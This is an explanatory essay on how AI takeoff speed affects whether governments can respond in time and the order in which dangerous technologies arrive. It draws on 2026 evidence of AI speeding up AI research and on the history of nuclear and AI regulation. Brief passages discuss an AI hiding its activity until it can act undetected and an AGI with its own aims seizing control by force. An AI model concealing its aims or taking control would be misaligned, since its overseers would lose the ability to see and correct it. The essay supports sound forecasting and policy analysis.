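# How AI takeoff speed affects governability and the order in which risky technologies arrive

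## What do takeoff speed, governability and order of arrival mean?

AI takeoff is the transition from artificial intelligence that roughly matches human experts to AI that far surpasses them. Published guesses about how long it would last range from minutes to centuries. Laws, agencies and treaties take time to make, so a short takeoff could end before governments have reacted to its start. AI also helps people build other things, including cheap weapons and tools of mass surveillance, so the length of takeoff affects whether those things appear before or after the most powerful AI.

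### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work human experts do. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) defines it as a system, or a collection of systems, that can perform virtually every cognitive task a human can. Davidson counts as a cognitive task any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks therefore include working out what is wrong and choosing a repair, but not turning the wrench.

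Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that shares its title with a later book, defines it slightly more strictly, as AI that is vastly superior to humans in every significant cognitive domain. The essay also describes how AI might reach that level quickly through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which an AI good enough at AI research writes a smarter version of itself, that version does the same, and each cycle takes less time than the last.

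People use these terms loosely, which affects estimates of takeoff speed. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, points out in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that people who expect AGI within a year or two tend to have a milder version of it in mind. Measuring takeoff from that milder version leaves more progress to make before superintelligence, so takeoff looks slower than it would under a strict definition.

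Governability is how far public institutions can notice a technology's dangers, decide on a response and enforce it before serious harm is done. All three steps have to fit between the first sign of danger and the harm, and a faster takeoff shortens that interval. Better institutions need less time to respond, so the same technology can be governable in a country that already has inspectors and ungovernable in one that would first have to set up an inspectorate.

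Order of arrival is the sequence in which technologies become usable, including whether a defence exists before the threat it counters. A reader of MichaelA's (2021) *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* gave the example of cheap benchtop DNA printers, which are safer if good screening of orders for dangerous sequences exists before the printers go on sale. Delaying both the printers and the screening by ten years would not change their order. MichaelA treats ordering as one possible reason for wanting slower technology, separate from wanting gradual change or more time in general. Norms and governing bodies fall outside ordering in that scheme because they are not technologies. They benefit from any extra time, so a delay that did not improve the order of arrival could still help governability.

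### Four measures of speed

The oldest common measure of takeoff speed is the time from human-level AI to superintelligence. Bostrom used it in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 6*, Katja Grace's reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, gives three categories: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days). Other writers use the same measure with different boundaries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, call a takeoff of some months fast. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, classes "months or years" as slow. A six-month takeoff is therefore moderate, fast or slow depending on the source. A usable convention is to call a takeoff fast if it lasts from days to about a year, and slow if it lasts from several years to decades.

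Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 to look at the world economy instead. In his definition, which Davidson quotes, a takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% today, so even this "slow" takeoff would be the fastest economic change in history. To count as slow, a takeoff must include some years in which AI has already changed a great deal but not yet everything. Davidson turns this idea into ratios by dividing each doubling time by the next. If successive doublings of output take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Ratios of 4 or more indicate a fast takeoff, and ratios of 2 or less a slow one. All five doublings since 1913 had ratios below 2.

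Output is useful as a measure because statisticians already track it, but AI can become very capable without noticeably changing it. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written debate, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expects growth to stay near 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. Christiano's test would correctly class that as a fast takeoff, since no four-year doubling comes first, but only after everyone had died. Yudkowsky expects steady growth until then because he thinks technology is often not what holds the economy back. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, but procedure takes months after that, so a better designer adds little to output. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who also forecasts AI, makes the related objection that the point of no return may come before growth accelerates at all.

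Davidson distinguishes between *capabilities takeoff speed*, which is how quickly AI systems improve as they approach and pass human intelligence, and *impact takeoff speed*, which is how quickly their effects on the world grow. For capability, Davidson mainly counts the years between the point at which AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and the point at which it could readily take over all of them. Each task is weighted by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that switching to AI would be profitable and that an organisation could do it within a year if it tried. There must also be enough computing power to run all the copies needed. For impact, one measure is the time it takes growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%, the rate at which Davidson expects people to struggle to keep up. The 20% starting point for capability is admittedly arbitrary. According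 to the report's summary, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a few isolated successes such as automated driving could produce 5%, and at 50% the transformation might already be under way.

How fast takeoff looks depends heavily on the starting point. Davidson's best guess in 2023 was about three years from 20% to 100%, and less than one more year from AGI to superintelligence. Readers who see only one of these numbers could take the same forecast for a fairly slow takeoff or a very fast one.

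Cotra measures something closer to what people outside the AI companies would see. She starts with the average pace at which engineers have improved batteries, materials, robots, spacecraft and similar hardware over the last 20 years. She then counts how many years of progress at that pace these fields make in each calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work in them. On the fast view, this figure barely changes during the months in which software improves itself to a far superhuman level. It then jumps, and technologies that human researchers would have needed centuries to develop appear within months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI cannot speed up its own development that much until machines also build the chips, power plants and factories it runs on, so the figure rises over several years and the physical signs appear earlier. Cotra suspects that many sceptics expect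 no takeoff on this measure, only somewhat faster research.

A lead in AI matters more when progress is faster. At the old pace, a country six months ahead in AI is six months ahead in weapons, but at 400 years of progress per calendar year, it is two centuries ahead. That might be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. If rivals have time to catch up, a multipolar outcome is more likely, in which several actors hold comparably powerful AI.

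### One takeoff, two speeds

The measures can give very different results, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in January 2030, reaches AGI that December, and reaches superintelligence nine months later. Licensing rules, wary customers and a shortage of robots then slow its adoption. Growth in world output passes 5% in 2033 but doesn't reach 20% until 2048. Output doubles within four years around 2050 and within one year some decades later. Physical technology makes three years of progress per calendar year by 2040 and ten by 2050.

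| Measure | Clearly fast | Clearly slow | The invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI to superintelligence | Minutes to days | Decades or centuries | Nine months: moderate in Bostrom's categories, fast by the one-year convention |
| Doublings of world output | A one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it | A four-year doubling first | Slow |
| Capability: from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | A month | 50 years | Eleven months: fast |
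| Impact: from 5% to 20% growth in output | A month | Many decades | Fifteen years: slow |
| Years of physical-technology progress per calendar year | A leap to centuries' worth within months | A climb over several years | Slower than Cotra's slow view |

A finance ministry that watched only growth figures would see nothing odd until 2033, well over a year after superintelligence existed. Fast capability with slow impact can therefore make AI harder to govern, because the danger may be present well before the evidence that would persuade a legislature to act. However, the rules that limit use in this case are themselves a form of government, and they may be what keeps the impact slow.

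AI's capabilities can also grow gradually while their impact arrives suddenly. Davidson describes a world in which regulation keeps AI out of the economy almost entirely until an AGI with its own aims takes control by force. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a milder version without a rebellion. If AI adds little to output until it is nearly able to replace people, steady technical progress produces a sudden jump in economic output.

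Cotra's measure is the most direct for the order of arrival, because weapons and sensors are physical technology. Assessing governability requires both of Davidson's measures, capability and impact, because capability determines when the danger starts and impact strongly affects when the public notices.

### Speed, timelines and continuity

CeSIA distinguishes timelines, which concern when takeoff begins, from takeoff speed, which concerns how long it lasts. Cotra thinks confusing the two hides most of the present disagreement. Many people now expect something they call AGI within a few years but are not alarmed, because they expect it to transform the physical world slowly. Short timelines and a slow takeoff can go together, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends that combination as a goal.

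Takeoff speed and timing are distinct but related. Davidson claims that a faster takeoff means a later AGI, while Cotra expects a slower takeoff to go with a later start. Both can be right, because Davidson holds fixed how hard AGI is to build and Cotra lets it vary. For a given difficulty, a fast takeoff means that the weaker systems before AGI did little to speed up research, so AGI took longer to reach. When the difficulty varies, whatever makes AI progress hard after the starting point probably also made it hard before.

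Takeoffs also differ in continuity, which is whether capability follows a trend that observers could have extended or jumps away from it. CeSIA describes continuity as a measure of surprise. Speed doesn't determine continuity, since fast growth can be steep and regular, while slow growth can consist of long quiet stretches and a few breakthroughs. Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power, whereas computer chips improved along a fairly smooth curve. One possible cause of jumps is an overhang, a stock of unused computing power or other inputs that would let AI advance suddenly once some limit is lifted.

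Continuity reassures regulators because a smooth trend lets them test weaker systems and prepare somewhat for stronger ones, but how much reassurance it should offer is disputed. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano expects very powerful AI to arrive before incredibly powerful AI and to have nearly as large an effect. Yudkowsky agrees that there will be precursors but denies that their effects must be similar. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which was almost critical an hour before it was critical, yet gave no useful warning to anyone outside the building. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing might likewise do nothing suspicious, while one that could hide everything might act. Christiano replies that developers work to make each system useful, which should keep usefulness rising smoothly. They disagree about how capability turns into effects, so showing that capability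 rises smoothly would not settle the dispute.

### Why dangerous tools could come before long-horizon superintelligence

Superintelligence, as defined above, is about how well an AI performs. Long-horizon superintelligence can also plan and carry out projects lasting months or years on its own. AI may become superb at short tasks well before it reaches that point, especially when the results can be checked quickly. For example, a program can be run to see if it crashes, and a predicted protein shape can be compared with a laboratory measurement. A two-year project provides few such checks. Whoever runs it has to choose what to try next, notice a mistake that went undetected months earlier, and find another supplier when the first one drops out.

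Skill at short tasks does not carry over to long ones because errors accumulate. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time and never catches its own mistakes will finish a ten-step job about 90% of the time, but a 500-step project less than 1% of the time. If a competent person checks each step and repeats any that fail, the errors no longer accumulate. The person can then manage the long project while relying on the AI for expertise they lack.

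Weapons research can work this way. *AI and cheap weapons* describes a group whose weapons did far less harm than they might have because its members understood them poorly, and argues that a capable enough AI could provide the missing knowledge. Medical researchers might build such an AI to study how viruses change, and it could also help somebody make a virus more dangerous. That person would still have to obtain materials and do the laboratory work, which are real obstacles that advice alone does not remove.

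Some dangerous tools could become usable before AI meets any strict definition of AGI. Long-horizon superintelligence needs superhuman ability in almost every field and the capacity to apply it over long projects, while a particular weapon needs AI help with only a limited set of problems, and people can do the rest. Other dangerous technologies may be out of reach without superintelligence. Bostrom listed advanced molecular manufacturing, the building of objects by placing molecules precisely, among the things a superintelligence could develop quickly, and human teams with short-task assistants may never manage it. How long the world would have the less demanding tools without superintelligence depends on takeoff speed. It would be a few months if AI passes from short tasks to long projects almost at once, and perhaps decades if it does not.

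## How fast is AI taking off, and what could slow it?

In November 2026, an outside evaluator with access to a leading AI company's internal data estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was doing much of the work. A fast takeoff depends on this kind of feedback, in which AI helps improve AI. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much each improvement contributes to the next and on the supply of inputs that better software cannot provide by itself, such as computer chips.

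### Three feedback loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, distinguishes three feedback loops in which AI can help build better AI. In the software loop, AI finds better training methods, better data and better ways of running a finished model, and the improved model continues the research. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months, although fine-tuning an existing one is much quicker. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research and design at firms such as Nvidia and TSMC. Factories then have to adopt the new designs and produce a stock of chips, which takes many months. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the labour of mining materials and of building and running chip factories. Building a new factory takes years.

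Forethought expects the software loop to start first, partly because it has the shortest delays. The work also happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can record how their own staff do it and train models on the recordings. Chip engineers work outside those companies, pass on much of their knowledge through apprenticeship, and have to test their ideas in physical experiments. Production should come last because it involves the widest range of tasks and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI.

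The slower loops, however, are more likely to accelerate once they are running. Forethought's rough odds of this, which leave out regulation and conflict, are 50% for software alone, 65% for chip technology alone, 80% for chip production alone and about 90% for all three together. If the software loop fizzles out, that would therefore probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. In one scenario that Forethought finds plausible, software improves rapidly until AI has gained the equivalent of a thousandfold increase in computing power, then slows, and progress accelerates more gradually as chips catch up. In another, software and chip technology never accelerate on their own, and progress starts at about the pace of 2020–2024 and speeds up only as robots build more factories.

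### When does the software loop accelerate?

Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the work that has ever gone into AI software) yields *r* doublings of software efficiency. Suppose also that efficiency gains increase research effort, because software that needs half the computing power lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Efficiency then doubles faster and faster if *r* is greater than 1, at a steady rate if *r* is 1, and more and more slowly if *r* is less than 1.

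If *r* = 2, efficiency doubles whenever the total work done grows by a factor of 1.41, the square root of 2. Starting from 100 units of work, the first doubling requires another 41 units. If that takes six months, the second doubling, which requires 59 units, takes only 4.2 months because the AI researchers are now twice as productive. The third requires 83 units but takes 3 months, because the researchers are now four times as productive as at the start. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before.

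| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6 months | 17 months | 48 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.3 months | 4.8 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 months | 3 months |
| 3.6 | 6 months | 3.6 months | 2.2 months |

Ideas become harder to find in every row of this table, including the last, since each doubling takes more work than the one before. Diminishing returns alone are therefore not an argument against acceleration, which depends on whether the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

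The values 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 are the low, central and high figures in an estimate by Davidson and Houlden, which Forethought cites. Forethought gives even odds because this range is too wide to settle whether the true value is above or below 1. The arithmetic also can't hold forever, since *r* = 2, taken literally, produces infinitely many doublings within 21 months. Forethought guesses that software efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, or 40 doublings, before it approaches physical limits. Training time would constrain acceleration much sooner. In the *r* = 2 case, the third doubling takes as long as training one new model, so any further acceleration would require shorter training runs or improvements that need no new run.

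### Scarce computers and stubborn tasks

The calculation above assumes that research effort doubles whenever the number of AI researchers does. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. In that model, doubling the labour without adding computing power raises effective effort by only 41%. In the *r* = 2 example, a team 1.41 times as productive would then have to do 59 units of work for the second doubling, which would again take six months, so progress would continue but no longer accelerate. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 should already include some of this discount, because it refers to a doubling of cognitive input alone.

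Companies can ease the constraint on computing power by buying chips. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports a rise in the number of experiments per researcher but notes that the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025. OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

Tasks that AI cannot automate could also break the loop. If researchers spend half their time writing code and half on work that AI cannot do, and each piece of research needs both, then even instantaneous coding would only double their output. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the evaluation group METR, has used a strict bottleneck of this kind to analyse how much Anthropic's work can speed up when coding gets faster, though others at METR disagree with the modelling. They disagree largely about how far extra coding can substitute for other work. For example, a team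 that can code almost instantly might run ten crude experiments instead of one carefully planned one, and so avoid part of the bottleneck. The share of work that AI cannot do also shrinks over time. If it fell from half to a tenth, the maximum speed-up would rise from twofold to tenfold.

### Evidence from inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether the software loop has started. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. As Lorica recounts in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, headcounts, records of training compute and test scores for unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before,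 and that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR thought the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

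Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. The 80% figure is especially hard to check because the reasoning behind it was also redacted. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Outsiders therefore have a believable estimate of the current speed but very little evidence about how long it can last.

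Released models give a weaker signal. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at these could see a single jump, with the Mythos model in the spring of 2026, and otherwise no change of pace. A steeper trend can also have causes other than automation, such as a new kind of model. Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a similar index, measured a rise of 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that do not reason at length before answering. METR also thinks that factors other than AI contributed to Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are growing fast in public models and getting harder to measure.

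If METR is right, Cotra argues, AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by far more than a factor of two. Overall progress combines better software with more computing power for training. If only software improves faster, it has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Under the simple model above, in which experiments matter as much as labour, that takes four to nine times as much labour, because the labour needed rises with the square of the speedup. Several months of faster progress have also used up the easier ideas, which raises the requirement further. Cotra's estimate is around ten times as much labour, with a lot of uncertainty.

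Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12 times, which fits the tenfold figure well but only weakly confirms it. METR (2026) criticised the small sample and question framing of an earlier Anthropic staff survey, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers of this kind. The tenfold figure means that AI already helps researchers enormously, but that scarce computing power and harder problems keep most of that help from becoming faster progress.

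Anthropic has a formal threshold for such acceleration. It meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that the company had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had passed an early-warning threshold by mid-July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Cotra notes that Anthropic said in a securities filing in the first week of November that it might meet its acceleration threshold imminently.

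### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic also estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 types. Claude investigated how staff carried out each type, and a separate Claude model then rated the role of AI on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. No type of work reached full autonomy, but more than 90% involved at least close collaboration with AI.

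An obvious weakness is that Claude is grading Claude. The jump from 1% to 26% also probably looks steeper than the underlying change. If most tasks were already close to the line between collaborating and leading, a modest improvement could have moved many of them across it in a few months. Extrapolating straight to full automation is risky because the remaining tasks may be much further from the line.

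OpenAI measures success task by task instead. Its November figures, which EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), give the share of assignments that its agents completed without human help:

| Assignment | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person two to four hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Work that would take a person four to eight hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
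| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August to mid-October) |
| Writing code to run and serve models | – | 25% (August to mid-October) |

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the increases don't measure improvements in the models alone. The true gain is larger than the table shows if people delegate harder work as they come to trust the agents, and smaller if they learn which jobs to avoid. The differences between types of task are better evidence of how strong the loop is. An agent that monitors training runs well and struggles with serving code saves a lot of time, but the jobs it does badly still pile up for people to do.

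Choosing what to work on is even further from automation. OpenAI reported in September that very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning, and that people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention. The software loop was therefore running by late 2026, but it still depended on people.

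### Forecasts after the METR report

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The group later drew back from those dates, and its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than its previous model had. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's predicted pace, and they raised that estimate to 75% in July. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

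METR's report changed the minds of Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, on 10 November, they all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up the AI. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. If AI progress followed those dates, most of the capability takeoff would fit into about a year.

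Their simple extrapolations put the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated futures in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, the speed-up they infer from METR's numbers. But even in the most aggressive version of that model, such a speed-up had a less than 4% chance. The simpler extrapolations deserve at least as much weight, because the full model's median now rests on these unlikely runs and the team could not say with confidence why its forecast was off.

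Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which faster research keeps making research faster, leads to superintelligence within a year. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano argued that AI's usefulness would rise smoothly. But according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), by November 2026 Christiano was predicting very rapid progress and a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months, and was calling for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. A takeover that soon would not fit the slow takeoff Christiano defined in 2018, though the progress leading up to it could still be smooth.

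These forecasts are less independent than their number suggests, because they all rely on the same METR report and on evidence METR could not publish. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat superintelligence that year as expected rather than just possible. Without any slowdown, he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

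### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and argue that its effects will unfold over decades rather than suddenly. They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products and adoption as separate stages, each with its own speed limit. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and working practices around it, which took some forty years. Hospitals, courts and banks have good reasons to adopt AI even more slowly, because mistakes there can do serious harm and a high benchmark score is poor evidence that a system will work in practice.

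In Davidson's terms this is mainly a claim about impact takeoff, while METR and the AI companies measure capability. The claim and the measurements could both be right, as in the hypothetical case in the previous section. But the late-2026 figures point to a weakness in the argument, which is that AI companies adopt their own tools almost at once. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The industry with the shortest adoption delay is therefore the one that builds better AI, and slow adoption elsewhere, such as in hospitals, does not hold it back.

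Narayanan and Kapoor's view leads them to recommend a policy they call resilience, in which governments make society better able to absorb harm from any source. This includes requiring companies to report incidents, building technical expertise inside government and strengthening defences at the point of attack. For instance, they would rely more on email filters and browser warnings to stop AI-written phishing than on models that refuse to write the messages. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few hands because doing so concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

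Much of this would be useful at any takeoff speed and does not require predicting a date. But resilience has to spread through the same slow institutions. A hospital that needs ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool may need nearly as long to replace its insecure computers, whereas an attacker can start using a new model the day it is released.

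## How fast can governing institutions respond?

Technology often changes faster than the laws and norms that govern it, which legal scholars call the pacing problem. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, describes regulators who need years to act on a technology that changes within months. The AI Futures Project's simple extrapolations suggest that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive between July 2027 and mid-2028. If they are right, governments that began work in December 2026 would have between seven and about eighteen months to prepare, which is less time than major laws and treaties usually take.

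### Five steps in a public response

A government has to notice a danger, agree on what to do, pass a law, staff a body to apply it, and then enforce it. AI can shorten parts of every step, but each step also has a slow part that depends on people.

| Step | What AI could speed up | What keeps it slow |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Sorting incident reports, testing models | Companies' willingness to disclose; officials' time to understand |
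| Agree | Summarising evidence, comparing options | Elections, bargaining, distrust between rival states |
| Legislate | Drafting, finding conflicts with existing law | Consultations, committee stages, votes |
| Staff | Routine analysis | Budgets, recruitment, learning from experience |
| Enforce | Scanning records, stopping a system automatically | Hearings, appeals, time for companies to comply |

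In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that governments can speed up information processing and formal, well-defined decisions, but not the thinking people must do about unfamiliar problems. Officials may also come to prefer routines that software can run and neglect slower work that requires judgement.

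As in AI research, the slowest step limits how much AI can speed up the whole process. If reaching agreement takes up half of a four-year response, AI that made every other step instantaneous would save only two years. AI tools for government could still be worth having, but they would help most with the steps that are already easiest to speed up.

These delays are not inevitable. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the quick agreement that made this possible came only after the attacks had killed nearly 3,000 people.

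### From nuclear fission to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

People recognized the danger of nuclear weapons quickly, but governments took much longer to agree on how to control them. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938. Eight months later, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about a possible bomb, and the United States tested one in July 1945. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology, but the Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, dates from 1957. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect in March 1970.

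It took 31 years to get from the discovery of nuclear fission to the Non-Proliferation Treaty entering into force. In that time, five countries tested nuclear bombs, countries built hydrogen bombs hundreds of times more powerful than the bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and missiles became able to carry warheads between continents in about half an hour. Enforcement took longer. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, a party to the treaty, had run a secret weapons programme, and the International Atomic Energy Agency did not adopt stronger inspection rules until 1997.

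### The EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act early, in April 2021, when few people outside the field had used a large language model. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the Act's later dates. The right-hand column below compares them with AI progress.

| Date | Stage of the Act | AI at the time |
|---|---|---|
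| April 2021 | Proposal | 19 months before ChatGPT |
| July 2024 | Publication of the final law | Two months before the first reasoning models |
| February 2025 | First bans apply | Models already outscore PhD-level experts on hard science questions |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | Two months before METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement begins | Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development |
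| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants | Inside the forecast range for a superhuman AI researcher |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Just after that range |

Politics accounts for only part of the seven years. The Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and technical standards are supposed to tell companies how to meet them. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these standards. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out in October 2026. The Commission had not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models such as GPT and Gemini.

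The missing standards were one reason the EU amended the Act in June 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules. The Council approved the change on 29 June, about seven months after the Commission proposed it (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The same amendment banned AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent, effective December 2026 according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. European institutions can therefore change a law within a year when they broadly agree, though much of this amendment gave companies and the institutions themselves more time. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and calls the changes mostly cosmetic.

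The EU's AI law might have been worse if it had passed sooner. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models; the Council and the Parliament added it during the negotiations. If the EU had finished within a year, the law would have left out the systems that soon mattered most. CFG worries that even the final Act came too early, because it could tie institutions to an approach that does not fit how AI develops. For instance, the Act does not cover defence or labour-market disruption.

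### American and Chinese law in December 2026

The United States still has no general federal law on the most powerful AI models. Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, launched a Senate effort on AI in June 2023, arguing that ordinary hearings would be too slow. The Senate held private meetings instead, but they did not produce such a law. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) calls the secrecy a consequential mistake. Some states moved faster. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require AI developers to disclose safety information, and Illinois followed in 2026. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

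By the November 2026 elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, lack of attention to AI was no longer the obstacle to governing it. More than half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In a letter to colleagues that month, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, wrote that the Senate was acting too slowly and suggested a select committee on AI (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2026). He also asked them to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without people. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026) reports a rival proposal for mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies and a joint congressional committee.

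These plans have to wait for the new Congress in January 2027. Hickenlooper expected Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats, but most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. The president can also veto whatever passes. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, had found lawmakers more willing to regulate in September but did not expect a quick result. The next Congress sits until January 2029, so the forecast range for a superhuman AI researcher falls within its term.

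China regulated generative AI quickly but has been slow to pass a general AI law. DigiChina's *Forum* (2023) describes rules on generative AI that officials drafted, revised heavily and brought into force on 15 August 2023, less than nine months after the release of ChatGPT. They could move quickly because the rules built on existing laws. In the same year the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work towards a general AI law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported on 4 November 2026 that there was still no such law, although an official of the state planning agency had just promised to speed up the work. China has no competitive elections to cause this delay, but its ministries still have to settle what a general law should cover and who should apply it.

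China moved faster on diplomacy. Its premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and lawmakers ratified the founding agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). That is quick for a treaty, but founding an organisation is much easier for states than accepting binding limits on what they may build.

### A century compressed into a decade

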